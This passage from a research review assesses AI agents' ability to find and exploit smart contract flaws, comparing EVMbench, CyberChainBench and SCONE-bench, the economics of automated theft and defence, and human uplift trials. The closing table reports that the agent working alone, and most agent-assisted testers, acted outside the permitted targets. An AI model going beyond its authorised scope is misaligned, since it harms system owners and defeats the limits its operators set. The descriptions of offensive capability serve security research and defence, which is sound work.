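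There was also no human baseline, so neither 10% nor 70% measures uplift. Nobody tested how many of the 20 exploits a beginner could build without the agent, or how many a professional could build under the same conditions. A beginner would probably score close to zero, but that wouldn't show how much of the agent's 10% a beginner could achieve by using it. A professional's score would help show how hard the cases were. If professionals also built only 14 of the 20 with the same guidance, the agent's six failures would look less like a weakness specific to AI.

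Finally, the sample is small, at 20 cases, and it isn't random, because it includes only successful attacks that somebody recorded. If it were a random sample of price manipulation thefts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32% without guidance, and from about 46% to 88% with it. These ranges don't overlap, so the guidance almost certainly helped on cases like these. The researchers also don't explain how they combined repeated runs of the same case into a single score.

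## Why smart contract tests disagree about the hardest step

Park and Gleason's agent almost always found the flaw, and when it failed, it was because it couldn't turn the flaw into money. Two months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had released a larger test called EVMbench, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. The developers reached the opposite conclusion, that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck."

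If finding flaws is the hardest step, any tool that gets better at it, including one built for defenders, makes theft possible for more people. But if building the exploit is the hardest step, better flaw-finding will do little for a novice until agents also get better at building exploits.

### EVMbench and its hints

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, describe the test and then repeat it with more agents. EVMbench contains 120 flaws from 40 sets of code, all taken from contests on Code4rena, where independent auditors race to find flaws in a project before a deadline. It has three tasks:

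- **Detection.** The agent reads the code and writes a report, and another AI model checks which of the known flaws appear in it.
- **Exploitation.** The agent attacks contracts running on a private test blockchain, and a program checks whether money has moved.
- **Patching.** The agent edits the code. It passes if the project's own tests still work and the attack no longer does.

The top scores were 45.6% for detection and 72.2% for exploitation. We can't conclude from these scores that finding flaws is the harder step, because the exploitation task covers only 24 flaws, which the developers had selected, and the agent also had to find those flaws before it could exploit them.

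An experiment with hints offers better support for the developers' conclusion. Peng and colleagues report the results in two forms. In one, an agent's exploitation score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when a person gave it context. In the other, which shows the effect in stages, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% without hints, 76.4% with hints about how the flaw worked, and 95.8% with further hints about the grading. Hints also raised patching scores, and GPT-5.2 reached 90.2% when hints identified the broken mechanism.

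A person who can explain the flaw to the agent adds about 14 percentage points to the 62.5% it reaches without that help. The grading hints, which no thief would get, added more, about 19 points. A skilled attacker might know something similar, such as exactly which funds a flaw exposes, but Peng and colleagues go too far when they credit the whole rise to human context.

As in Park and Gleason's experiment, there was no human baseline, so the results don't measure uplift. A person who understands the flaw might have written most of the exploits without the agent, in which case it mainly saves time.

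### Twenty-two new thefts

Peng and colleagues ran their experiments between 28 February and 8 March 2026. They tried 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on EVMbench's own detection tasks and 15 on its exploitation tasks. The best scores were 47.5% for detection and 61.1% for exploitation, roughly in line with EVMbench's original results.

They then collected 22 real thefts that had happened after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded cases (65%). Five agents also tried to exploit the flaws, each with six hours per theft and a copy of the blockchain from just before the attack. An attempt counted as a success if it would have made any net profit, but all 110 attempts failed.

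The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. They knew too little about the other contracts the target depended on, gave up after several failed transactions, or couldn't put together the series of steps needed for a successful attack. Park and Gleason saw similar failures.

Zero successes in 110 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts covered only 22 thefts. If the thefts were a random sample, an agent with a true success rate of up to about 15% could plausibly have failed at all of them. Park and Gleason's agent succeeded in 10% of cases without guidance, so the two results are compatible.

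Finding the flaw was also still an obstacle. In four of the 22 cases, no agent found it, and in another five, only one of the eight agents did. A novice relying on one of these agents would often have been stuck before attempting an exploit.

Both groups have commercial interests. OpenAI sells agents, and Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company that benefits if clients believe they still need human auditors.

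### A third set of results

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested detection, exploitation and patching on 541 real thefts from DeFiHackLabs, the collection that Park and Gleason also used. Codex with GPT-5.5 did best overall, scoring 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching.

| Test | Cases | Help with exploitation | Best detection score | Best exploitation score |
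| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVMbench, original | 120 contest flaws, 24 of them for exploitation | None in the main test | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| EVMbench, re-run by Peng and colleagues | The same | None | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| New thefts, Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts after mid-February 2026 | None | 65.0% | 0% |
| CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues | 541 thefts from 2020 to 2026, 200 of them for exploitation | Type of flaw and the function containing it | 37.5% | 43.7% |

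Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted exploits in both of the tests based on real thefts, scoring 20.2% on CyberChainBench but failing on all 22 of the new thefts. An agent that succeeded 20% of the time would fail all 22 less than 1% of the time. Since chance is unlikely to explain the gap and the model was the same, the difference must come from the test conditions.

The scores may differ because the agents had different information. Huang and colleagues told their agent the type and location of the flaw, to measure exploit-writing separately from discovery. The agents that attempted the 22 new thefts had no such help. Extra time can't explain the higher score, since CyberChainBench allowed 30 minutes per case instead of six hours. But the thefts and the scaffold also differed, and no one has measured how much hints would help on the 22 new thefts.

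### Answers in the training data

EVMbench cuts agents off from the internet, but the models could have already read the answers in training. About 36 of the 40 sets of code come from contests that ended before August 2025, and the auditors' reports are public. The training data of Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts.

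It is less clear whether the models remembered the old contests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence of memorisation. Claude Opus 4.6 was actually better at detecting flaws in the new thefts than in the old contests, but the comparison is loose because each theft had a single flaw, while a contest often had several.

Huang and colleagues have more direct evidence. Detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower on the 86 thefts from 2025 or later than on older ones, while exploitation scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. For Claude Opus 4.7, detection fell from 36.3% to 20.9% and exploitation from 44.9% to 38.8%. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can name a flaw it has read about but still has to write a working exploit. Newer thefts may also involve subtler flaws.

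They say these 86 thefts happened after every model's training data ends, but that conflicts with the August 2025 cutoff of GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested. Some of the thefts may therefore be in its training data, in which case the true drop could be larger.

If contamination mostly helps models detect flaws, it makes finding flaws look easier than it is, so removing the contamination would strengthen EVMbench's claim about discovery. The effect of contamination also seems too small to explain the 110 failures, because Claude Opus 4.7's exploitation score fell so little on the newer thefts.

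### Flaws that weren't flaws

Some of EVMbench's answers also appear to be wrong. OpenZeppelin reviewed the newest audits in the set, which the models were least likely to have memorised, and found four flaws labelled "high severity" that it says nobody could exploit. One supposedly lets a user cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin says the contract erases the order's owner at the first cancellation, so the second attempt fails.

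An agent would lose a point for correctly judging this code to be safe and gain one for repeating the contest report. Four items out of 120 can change a detection score by only 3.3 percentage points, but OpenZeppelin checked only part of the set, so there may be more. Such errors make discovery look harder than it is, whereas contamination makes it look easier. The company sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has reasons to criticise a rival's test, but its objections concern public code and anyone with the expertise can check them.

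### Easier cases and looser scoring

EVMbench's exploitation task runs on a new, nearly empty blockchain. A real contract usually depends on other contracts, whose balances and prices determine whether an attack is profitable. The tests using the 22 new thefts reproduced those conditions, which probably explains much of the fall from 61.1% to zero.

Even within EVMbench, some cases were far easier than others. Agents reliably handled familiar mistakes, such as a function that anyone can call when only the owner should be able to. But the 24 flaws are grouped into 16 exploitation tasks, and Peng and colleagues found three that none of the 15 combinations they tried could solve. These three required several interactions with the contracts. The average score therefore depends heavily on how many simple cases the developers chose to include.

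Difficulty estimates aren't a reliable way to correct for this. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read a worked solution for each theft and sort the cases by how long the exploit would take to write, from under 30 minutes to over two hours. They say every model got steadily worse from easy to hard cases, but in their own exploitation figures GPT-5.5 scored 39.8% on easy cases, 50.5% on medium ones and 33.2% on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.7 also did best on the medium cases. This pattern is consistent with jagged capability, although the difficulty labels may be poor.

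Scoring also affects the comparison. EVMbench gives partial credit for stealing part of the available funds, so in the re-run Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% on exploitation but fully completed only 5 of 16 tasks (31%). CyberChainBench also gives partial credit, based on how much of the original thief's profit the agent obtained, so GPT-5.5's score of 43.7% is not its success rate. Partial credit can't explain the 110 failures, however, because any net profit would have counted as a success.

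The rules for detection differ even more. In EVMbench and on the 22 new thefts, the agent could list any number of suspected flaws without losing points for false alarms. In CyberChainBench, it had to name both the right function and the right type of flaw. GPT-5.5 got the function right 50.8% of the time, the type 56.4%, and both 37.5%. The most common mistake was to label an accounting error as price manipulation, and the two can be hard to tell apart. An agent able to exploit a flaw could therefore still score zero for detecting it.

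Some of the disagreement may be noise. GPT-5.3-Codex led the original exploitation ranking with 72.2%, but its best result on the same tasks in the re-run was 49.7%. GPT-5.2 did better at its lowest reasoning setting (37.5%) than at its medium one (16.7%). Peng and colleagues suggest that it overthought simple attacks, but they ran most combinations only once, and the score is out of 24 points, so a few lucky or unlucky cases change it a lot. They also reached the models through a third-party service, which may not have served exactly the same versions.

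### Scaffolds and borrowed expertise

The EVMbench developers mostly tested each company's models in that company's own scaffold, so a good score could reflect the model or the scaffold. Peng and colleagues tried to separate the two by running three models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, as well as in the companies' own products. The models detected more flaws in OpenCode in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. The largest gap was six flaws out of 120, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single run.

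Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, found even less difference between scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 26.7%, 28.3% and 28.3% on EVMbench's detection task in three standard scaffolds. Switching between general-purpose scaffolds doesn't seem to matter much.

Specialised scaffolds can help a model find more flaws. *Shuttle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises the workflow an agent follows when it audits a contract. After eight rounds of revision, with the same model, the average share of known flaws the agent found rose from 28.6% to 70.3% on 13 projects that had not been used to revise the workflow. Some of a model's apparent weakness at discovery may therefore come from how people use it.

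A novice can't build such a system but may be able to download one. Gao and colleagues collected 83 public "skills" for auditing smart contracts. A skill is a folder of instructions and reference material that an agent can open when relevant. The researchers installed all 83 but did not tell the agents to use them. GPT-5.5 opened at least one in every audit, and its detection score rose from 65.8% to 80.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any, and its score barely changed, from 51.7% to 53.3%.

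These skill folders are a fairer test of borrowed expertise than the guidance Park and Gleason wrote, which was based on the same thefts they were testing. People outside the experiment wrote the skills, and a beginner could install them without understanding them. The gain may still be partly artificial, because the EVMbench flaws were public and some of the skills contain case studies of past incidents. The skills also cover common mistakes much better than flaws specific to DeFi, and the experiment measured only detection.

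Detecting more flaws also produces more false leads. Without the skills, GPT-5.5 reported 274 flaws, 79 of which matched a known one. Some of the rest may be real flaws that the auditors missed, but most are probably wrong. An expert can discard many of them by reading the code. A novice's best filter is to have the agent try to profit from each one in simulation, which works only if the agent is good at exploitation.

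### Newer models

The best published score on EVMbench's detection task rose from 47.5% in March 2026 to 65.8% with GPT-5.5, which Gao and colleagues tested without skills using software from late May. Models have also improved at exploitation. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the flaws behind all 12 of the newer thefts, and it had to find each flaw itself. The thefts came to light after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain this result. However, the model had eight tries at each theft, and the researchers counted the best one. For one of the 12 thefts, it was the only model they tested that succeeded.

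This result is very different from 110 failures, and Epoch AI also found a big jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws in other kinds of software. But the age of the models can't explain the whole difference, because Xiao and colleagues had already found that agents older than those in the March experiment could exploit some contracts robbed after the agents' training data ended. The choice of thefts must also matter, and the number of tries may matter too.

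None of the models in these exploitation tests came out after June 2026, so the results don't show whether the strongest newer models are still weak at any step of this kind of theft.

### Who gets stuck where

A model's weaker step can change even from one version to the next. In the EVMbench re-run, Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 at detection, with 16.7%, but joint fourth of 15 at exploitation, with 45.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found twice as many flaws (35.0%) but scored lower at exploitation (32.0%). Someone who could find flaws unaided would therefore have got more help from the older model.

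A person who can't spot flaws needs the model to both find and exploit one, so the success rates for the two steps have to be multiplied. On CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 scores 37.5% for detection and 43.7% for exploitation, which gives about 16% for the whole job. A person who already knows the flaw starts from 43.7%, so their knowledge almost triples the success rate. This estimate is rough because the exploitation score measures profit, the strict detection rules miss some real understanding, and flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to exploit.

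EVMbench therefore supports its developers' conclusion only for people using early 2026 agents on fairly self-contained contracts, who could have exploited the flaw if someone had explained it to them. On the 22 new thefts, exploitation was the last mile, because even the agents that found the flaw failed to exploit it. An expert working with the agent might have done better, but nobody tested that. With Claude Mythos Preview, neither step stopped the agent on the 12 thefts in simulation. Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so most novices in May 2026 were held back by not being able to use it. Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

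Defenders also have a last-mile problem. CyberChainBench gave agents the type of flaw, its location and the transactions used in the attack, yet the best overall agent produced a working fix in only 23.4% of cases. Patches often blocked the attack but disrupted legitimate use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of them also let legitimate users carry on as before. The success rate on EVMbench was much higher, at 90.2%, but its test did not replay real customers' transactions. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts had a design that lets developers replace the code after launch, so most could not have accepted a fix.

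## What automated smart contract theft costs and earns

A thief who runs an agent over thousands of contracts pays for every run, including the many that find nothing. Profit depends on how often the agent succeeds, how much it takes each time, and who else is after the same money. Xiao and colleagues tried to measure whether such theft is profitable with SCONE-bench, which they published in December 2025 after a project with Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

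### Why count dollars

Most security tests report how many targets an agent broke into, which counts a small theft the same as a huge one. On one contract in SCONE-bench, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other places with the same flaw. The gap was much larger when Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested an agent called A1 on a flaw in SafeMoon, a cryptocurrency project. The real thief had taken $8.6 million, but A1 made about $10,000, partly because Gervais and Zhou hadn't designed it to maximise revenue.

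Xiao and colleagues also argue that dollars mean more to policymakers than success rates do. But the total depends heavily on how much money happened to be in each contract. Among 48 thefts from 2025, the researchers found almost no relationship between how complex a contract's code was and how much the thief took, so a model can gain millions by solving one easy case. Huang and colleagues also counted dollars in CyberChainBench. On average, GPT-5.4 obtained 43% of the original thieves' profits and GPT-5.5 obtained 44%, but GPT-5.4 made $25.3 million in total and GPT-5.5 made $57.4 million. The median theft in that collection was worth $49,000, while the mean was $2.1 million.

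### Contracts with known flaws

SCONE-bench consists of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each attempt, an AI agent gets the contract's source code, details such as its balances, and up to an hour on a simulated blockchain.

Xiao and colleagues gave ten models eight attempts at each of 405 contracts. Together, the models exploited 207 (51%), for $550.1 million in simulated funds. A contract counted as exploited if any model succeeded in any attempt, so these totals don't measure any single model's performance.

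To reduce the chance that the models had already seen the attacks, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts that were robbed after its own, more recent training data ended, for $3.7 million.

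Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 altogether, or $22,000 each on average. Opus 4.5 made $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from a single contract. Gervais and Zhou's A1 took $9.33 million from 26 contracts, and 92% of that also came from one contract.

Two large thefts make the growth in revenue hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report that simulated revenue from the newer thefts doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. Revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold, while the share of contracts that the best models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold. Without the two largest thefts, revenue would have risen only about 70-fold, which is still very fast. The exact doubling time therefore depends a lot on when a model first managed those two.

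Xiao and colleagues tested agents on 34 thefts from one collection, which excluded thefts that relied on deception or stolen keys, and they pointed the agents at contracts they already knew to be vulnerable. Their conclusion that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 is therefore too strong.

Testing on known flaws also makes theft look much more profitable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.5 made its $57.4 million on CyberChainBench at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 for all 200 cases. Every contract had a flaw, and the researchers told the agent what kind it was and where to look. A real thief could not expect the same return, because they would also have to pay to search for flaws.

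### Searching for new flaws

On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each, in simulation, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in total.

Both flaws were simple programming mistakes. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated a user's rewards also increased the user's balance. The other contract didn't properly check who was entitled to some of the fees it collected. Neither flaw resembled the multi-step price manipulations that Park and Gleason's agent failed at.

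The researchers worked out the costs for GPT-5, which was the cheaper of the two models.

| GPT-5's search | Total | Per contract searched | Per exploit found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model costs | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Difference | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

Nearly all of the search's cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing. The two flaws it did find were worth about 6% more than the whole search cost, and missing either one would have caused a loss. If the agent had found only the more valuable flaw, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost roughly $1,000.

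Two finds are also too few to estimate how often such a search succeeds. The agent found a usable flaw in about 1 in 1,400 contracts. If these contracts were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 400. At the same average revenue per exploit, the result would range from a loss of about $3,000 to a profit of about $10,000.

Profit also depended on timing. The first contract held more money earlier in the year, and the same exploit would have made nearly $19,000 in June, raising the total profit from $218 to over $16,000. The experiment is good evidence that agents could find and exploit new flaws in live contracts by late 2025, but weak evidence that doing so would have made money, even before counting the expenses that the profit figure leaves out.

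### Labour, cash and rivals

The $3,476 covers only the model, not the time the researchers spent building the agent, selecting the contracts and checking the results. A programmer charging $110 an hour would use up the whole profit in two hours.

The sum accounts for one part of cashing out, which is converting stolen tokens into the blockchain's own currency. An exploit counted only if the agent ended up with more of that currency. This conversion can be difficult. In one of Gervais and Zhou's cases, A1 could create tokens for itself but found no market where it could sell them, so it had to redeem them another way and made about $3,900. The simulations leave out the rest of cashing out and the risk of getting caught.

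The agent has no competitors on a copied blockchain, but on the real one, other people also found both of the new flaws. An anonymous "white hat", a hacker who looks for flaws in order to protect people, rescued the money in the first contract and returned it to its owners while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging to do so. An attacker exploited the second flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000.

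A rival can take some of the money during the theft. In January 2026, an attacker drained a pool of funds at Makina Finance, a DeFi service. According to The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026), the money went to two addresses, one controlled by the attacker and the other by an "MEV builder". Builders assemble transactions into blocks and can profit from how they order them. Rekt's *Makina* puts the loss at about $4.13 million and reports that the builder captured most of it, whereas a simulation would have counted the full amount as the attacker's.

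### The 2026 update

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran an updated SCONE-bench on 12 thefts reported after the start of that year. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but with only 12 thefts, one or two large ones could again strongly affect the trend.

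The update did not repeat the search of contracts with no known flaws, so it shows that a stronger agent can take much more money from vulnerable contracts, but not how much a thief would spend finding them.

The Makina theft, one of the 12, was a price manipulation. The attacker used a $280 million flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, to distort the figures that Makina relied on for its prices. It was the only theft that Mythos Preview alone could reproduce.

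This makes it unlikely that the earlier failures on price manipulation reflected a lasting limit of AI agents. Park and Gleason's agent exploited only 2 of 20 such cases without guidance. In Gervais and Zhou's tests of models from mid-2025, 10 of 36 incidents went unsolved by every model, and manipulation of a trading pool's reserves was one of the recurring obstacles. A stronger agent, Mythos Preview, has now solved a case of the same general kind, but one success in up to eight attempts doesn't show how often it would succeed at price manipulation, or whether it could solve all the cases that the older agents failed.

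Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it rates as stronger overall at cyber tasks than any of its earlier models. They couldn't improve on 12 successes out of 12, so showing progress on this test would require harder cases or a stricter measure, such as the share of single attempts that succeed.

### When attackers and defenders break even

Gervais and Zhou compare a hypothetical attacker and defender who search new contracts with the same agent. The attacker takes whatever a flaw is worth, while the defender reports it for a bug bounty, a reward that some projects pay for finding flaws. They estimate that the attacker breaks even when the average flaw is worth $6,000, but the defender needs it to be worth $60,000.

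Four assumptions produce these numbers:

- Searching one contract costs $3.
- One contract in 1,000 has a flaw worth exploiting.
- Attacker and defender are equally likely to get to it first.
- The bounty is 10% of what a thief could have taken.

If V is the value of the flaw, c is the cost of a search, ρ is the share of contracts with a flaw and b is the bounty rate, the expected profits per search are:

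- Attacker: ρV/2 − c
- Defender: bρV/2 − c

Searching 1,000 contracts costs $3,000 and finds one flaw on average. The attacker reaches the flaw before anyone else half the time, so the flaw must be worth $6,000 for the attacker to break even. A defender who receives a tenth as much for the same flaw needs it to be worth $60,000.

The tenfold gap therefore comes entirely from the assumed bounty rate, not from A1's performance. The dollar thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If only 1 contract in 100,000 has a usable flaw, they rise to $600,000 and $6 million. Gervais and Zhou report that their strongest model cost $3.59 per run on average, which would raise the original thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000. The formulas also assume that somebody always finds the flaw, but A1 succeeded in only 17 of 27 cases on their main set of past thefts. Allowing for failures would raise both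 thresholds further.

If an attacker and a defender were equally likely to win the race to each contract, the small profit from the search by Xiao and colleagues would become a loss. The attacker would expect about $1,850 in revenue and $3,476 in costs. A defender on a 10% bounty would expect about $185 in revenue. Contracts holding more money would change both results, but a thief would probably face more competition for them.

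Real bounties may be far below 10% of the money at risk. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that found 16 new flaws that projects acknowledged or fixed. The researchers say this helped secure over $70.6 million, but they earned only $2,900 in bounties, compared with about $7 million at a 10% rate. The comparison may be unfair, because a thief might not have been able to steal all of the $70.6 million and some of the projects may not have offered bounties. But if other researchers receive similarly low bounties, Gervais and Zhou's model overestimates what defenders earn from them.

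However, projects can provide most of their own defence instead of relying on bounty hunters. A contract's owner could lose everything in it, so the owner has as much incentive as a thief to search for flaws, and can do so before launch, when there is no race. Suppose a thief were certain to exploit any flaw left in the contract, and the owner's agent always found the flaw. With the same $3 cost and 1-in-1,000 rate, a search would pay for itself on any contract that would hold more than $3,000. This leaves out the cost of checking and fixing what the agent reports, but that cost would have to be very high to justify skipping the search on a contract holding millions.

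### Using the same agents as auditors

An agent that can steal from a contract can also test it before anyone deposits money. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench so that developers could run it on their own code before launch. They released it publicly despite the risk of misuse because, they argued, attackers already had strong financial reasons to build something similar. OpenAI also urges developers to make AI-assisted auditing routine. Peng and colleagues present agents as an additional defence, since costly thefts remain common despite audit contests and reviews by security firms.

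Gervais and Zhou dated the flaws behind 19 past thefts and found that about half had been open to attack for more than 24 days. They then estimated how often A1 would have produced a working exploit before the real thief struck. With their strongest model, the chance fell from 46.5% if A1 started as soon as the flaw appeared to 21% if it started a week later. Their summary reports a steeper drop, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range accounts for A1's failures.

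These estimates also assume that only defenders have the agent. If thieves use agents too, they will probably rob vulnerable contracts in less than 24 days.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one profitable flaw, while defenders must check every suspected flaw by hand. Code4rena, the audit contest site, discourages AI-generated reports because so many are invalid. Defenders are at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than this suggests, because developers can also have an agent test each suspected flaw in simulation and start with those an attacker could profit from.

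Missed flaws are a bigger problem for defenders than for thieves. Huang, Ji and colleagues ran three agents on 387 contracts with real flaws, in a setting adapted from SCONE-bench, and the agents correctly identified the cause only 23.5% of the time. A thief can move on to another contract when an agent fails, but a developer who relied on one of these agents would have launched most of the contracts with the flaw still in them. Stronger agents will miss fewer flaws, but a clean report from an agent that misses most of them is weak evidence that the code is safe.

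Finding a flaw after launch may not help even where the code can still be changed, because many developers are anonymous. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two contracts in which their agents had found new flaws. One developer never replied, and the researchers found no way to contact the other.

Huang, Ji and colleagues propose making live contracts harder for agents to analyse. Their system splits a contract across several addresses, so an agent has to work out how the parts fit together before it can look for flaws. The source code stays public, and auditors hired by the project get a map of the parts. In their tests, this cut the agents' success rate at identifying flaws from 23.5% to 6.6%. But it also makes work harder for independent researchers, who get no map, including any white hat who might otherwise have rescued the money. The flaw remains in the contract,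 so the protection may only help until agents get better at this kind of analysis.

### What the dollar figures mean for novices

These experiments measured only what the models could do autonomously. None included a person trying to rob a contract, with or without an agent, so the $109 per exploit is not an estimate of what a novice could expect to earn, and the $35 million does not measure how much more people could steal with an agent's help.

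The closest thing to a baseline is Gervais and Zhou's comparison of A1 with fuzzers, older tools that try many inputs on a program until something goes wrong. On 27 past thefts, A1 produced profitable or at least working exploits for 17, compared with 10 for a fuzzer called ItyFuzz. A newer fuzzer, VERITE, had exploited all 27, but only because the set was made up of its successes. On the most valuable contract, VERITE made $17 million and A1 made $8.6 million.

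Someone who knew how to use the fuzzer VERITE would have gained little from A1 on these 27 contracts. A novice who couldn't use a fuzzer might have gained much more, since an agent takes instructions in ordinary language, but measuring that would have required a test with novices.

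## Trials of people attacking with and without AI

The best direct evidence of uplift in attacks on ordinary computer systems comes from a randomised controlled trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. RAND published the trial in May 2026.

### RAND's trial

In a RAND trial between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks, half with access to AI and half, the control group, without it. RAND wanted to learn about attackers less skilled than expert security researchers, so it sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

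The challenges formed three attack chains of differing difficulty and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models at the time. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out each step themselves.

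On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant.

On the harder chains, these chatbots weren't enough to get such people to the end in eight hours. The chatbots may still have helped, but a test that everyone fails can't show which group came closer. RAND recommends that future studies concentrate on the bottleneck tasks, where a little more help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

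Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they compare only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers in the AI group were less skilled on average than those in the control group, and AI could speed up a given person by more than 2.2 times.

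Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, which RAND says made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, and the same models might have helped more without them. Refusals may also hold back beginners more than others. In a student hacking competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the refusals occurred in the chats of people with little experience of using AI for security work.

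### Why an 18-point gap can be insignificant

In a small trial, a handful of people can account for an 18-point gain. In a hypothetical trial with 40 novices using AI and 40 working without it, completion rates of 48% and 30% would mean that about 19 people finished with AI and 12 without, a difference of seven.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from the standard error of the difference:

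- Standard error: √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.48 × 0.52/40) ≈ 0.107
- 95% interval: 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.107, or roughly −3 to 39 percentage points

The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. It also includes 39 points, so the result is compatible both with AI doing nothing for novices and with AI more than doubling the number who finish. The example is probably close to RAND's situation, since 157 people divided evenly between two tiers and two conditions would give about 39 per group.

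If AI really raised completion from 30% to 48%, a trial with 40 people per group would fail to find a significant difference about six times in ten. To detect that difference four times in five, researchers would need about 110 people per group, or 220 novices in total, which is more than RAND had. Few studies are that big. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies, and the median study the experts discussed had 110 participants in total.

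The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but with 40 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. RAND describes this as limited evidence, which may overstate its strength.

### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would have helped them throughout. RAND thinks AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and the motivation to keep going.

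Onboarding helps few additional people finish while a later step still stops nearly everyone, as is true of any help with an early step. It would help more people finish if better tools removed that later obstacle.

Some of the pattern may come from the difficulty of the later questions. If hardly anyone in either group could answer them, the gains would have appeared mainly on the earlier questions, even if AI was just as helpful later on.

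Other studies, though, suggest that beginners benefit from orientation. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices learning to do capture-the-flag challenges, concludes that AI agents give structure to an unfamiliar task, which makes it easier to start. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, one participant with no experience in any of the subjects kept asking the assistant for explanations and applied the answers to new tasks. They solved several challenges and came second among the players with no experience, but said afterwards that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

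### Experienced testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found much larger effects, but in more skilled people. All 40 participants had done penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to work with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other person could not use a language model.

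Each participant had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same practice network. Part of it was exposed to the outside, and the rest was an internal network that they could reach only by breaking in. Participants reported each weakness they could demonstrate. Security experts checked the reports and gave each valid finding 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own, with the same time limit.

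| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Had a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

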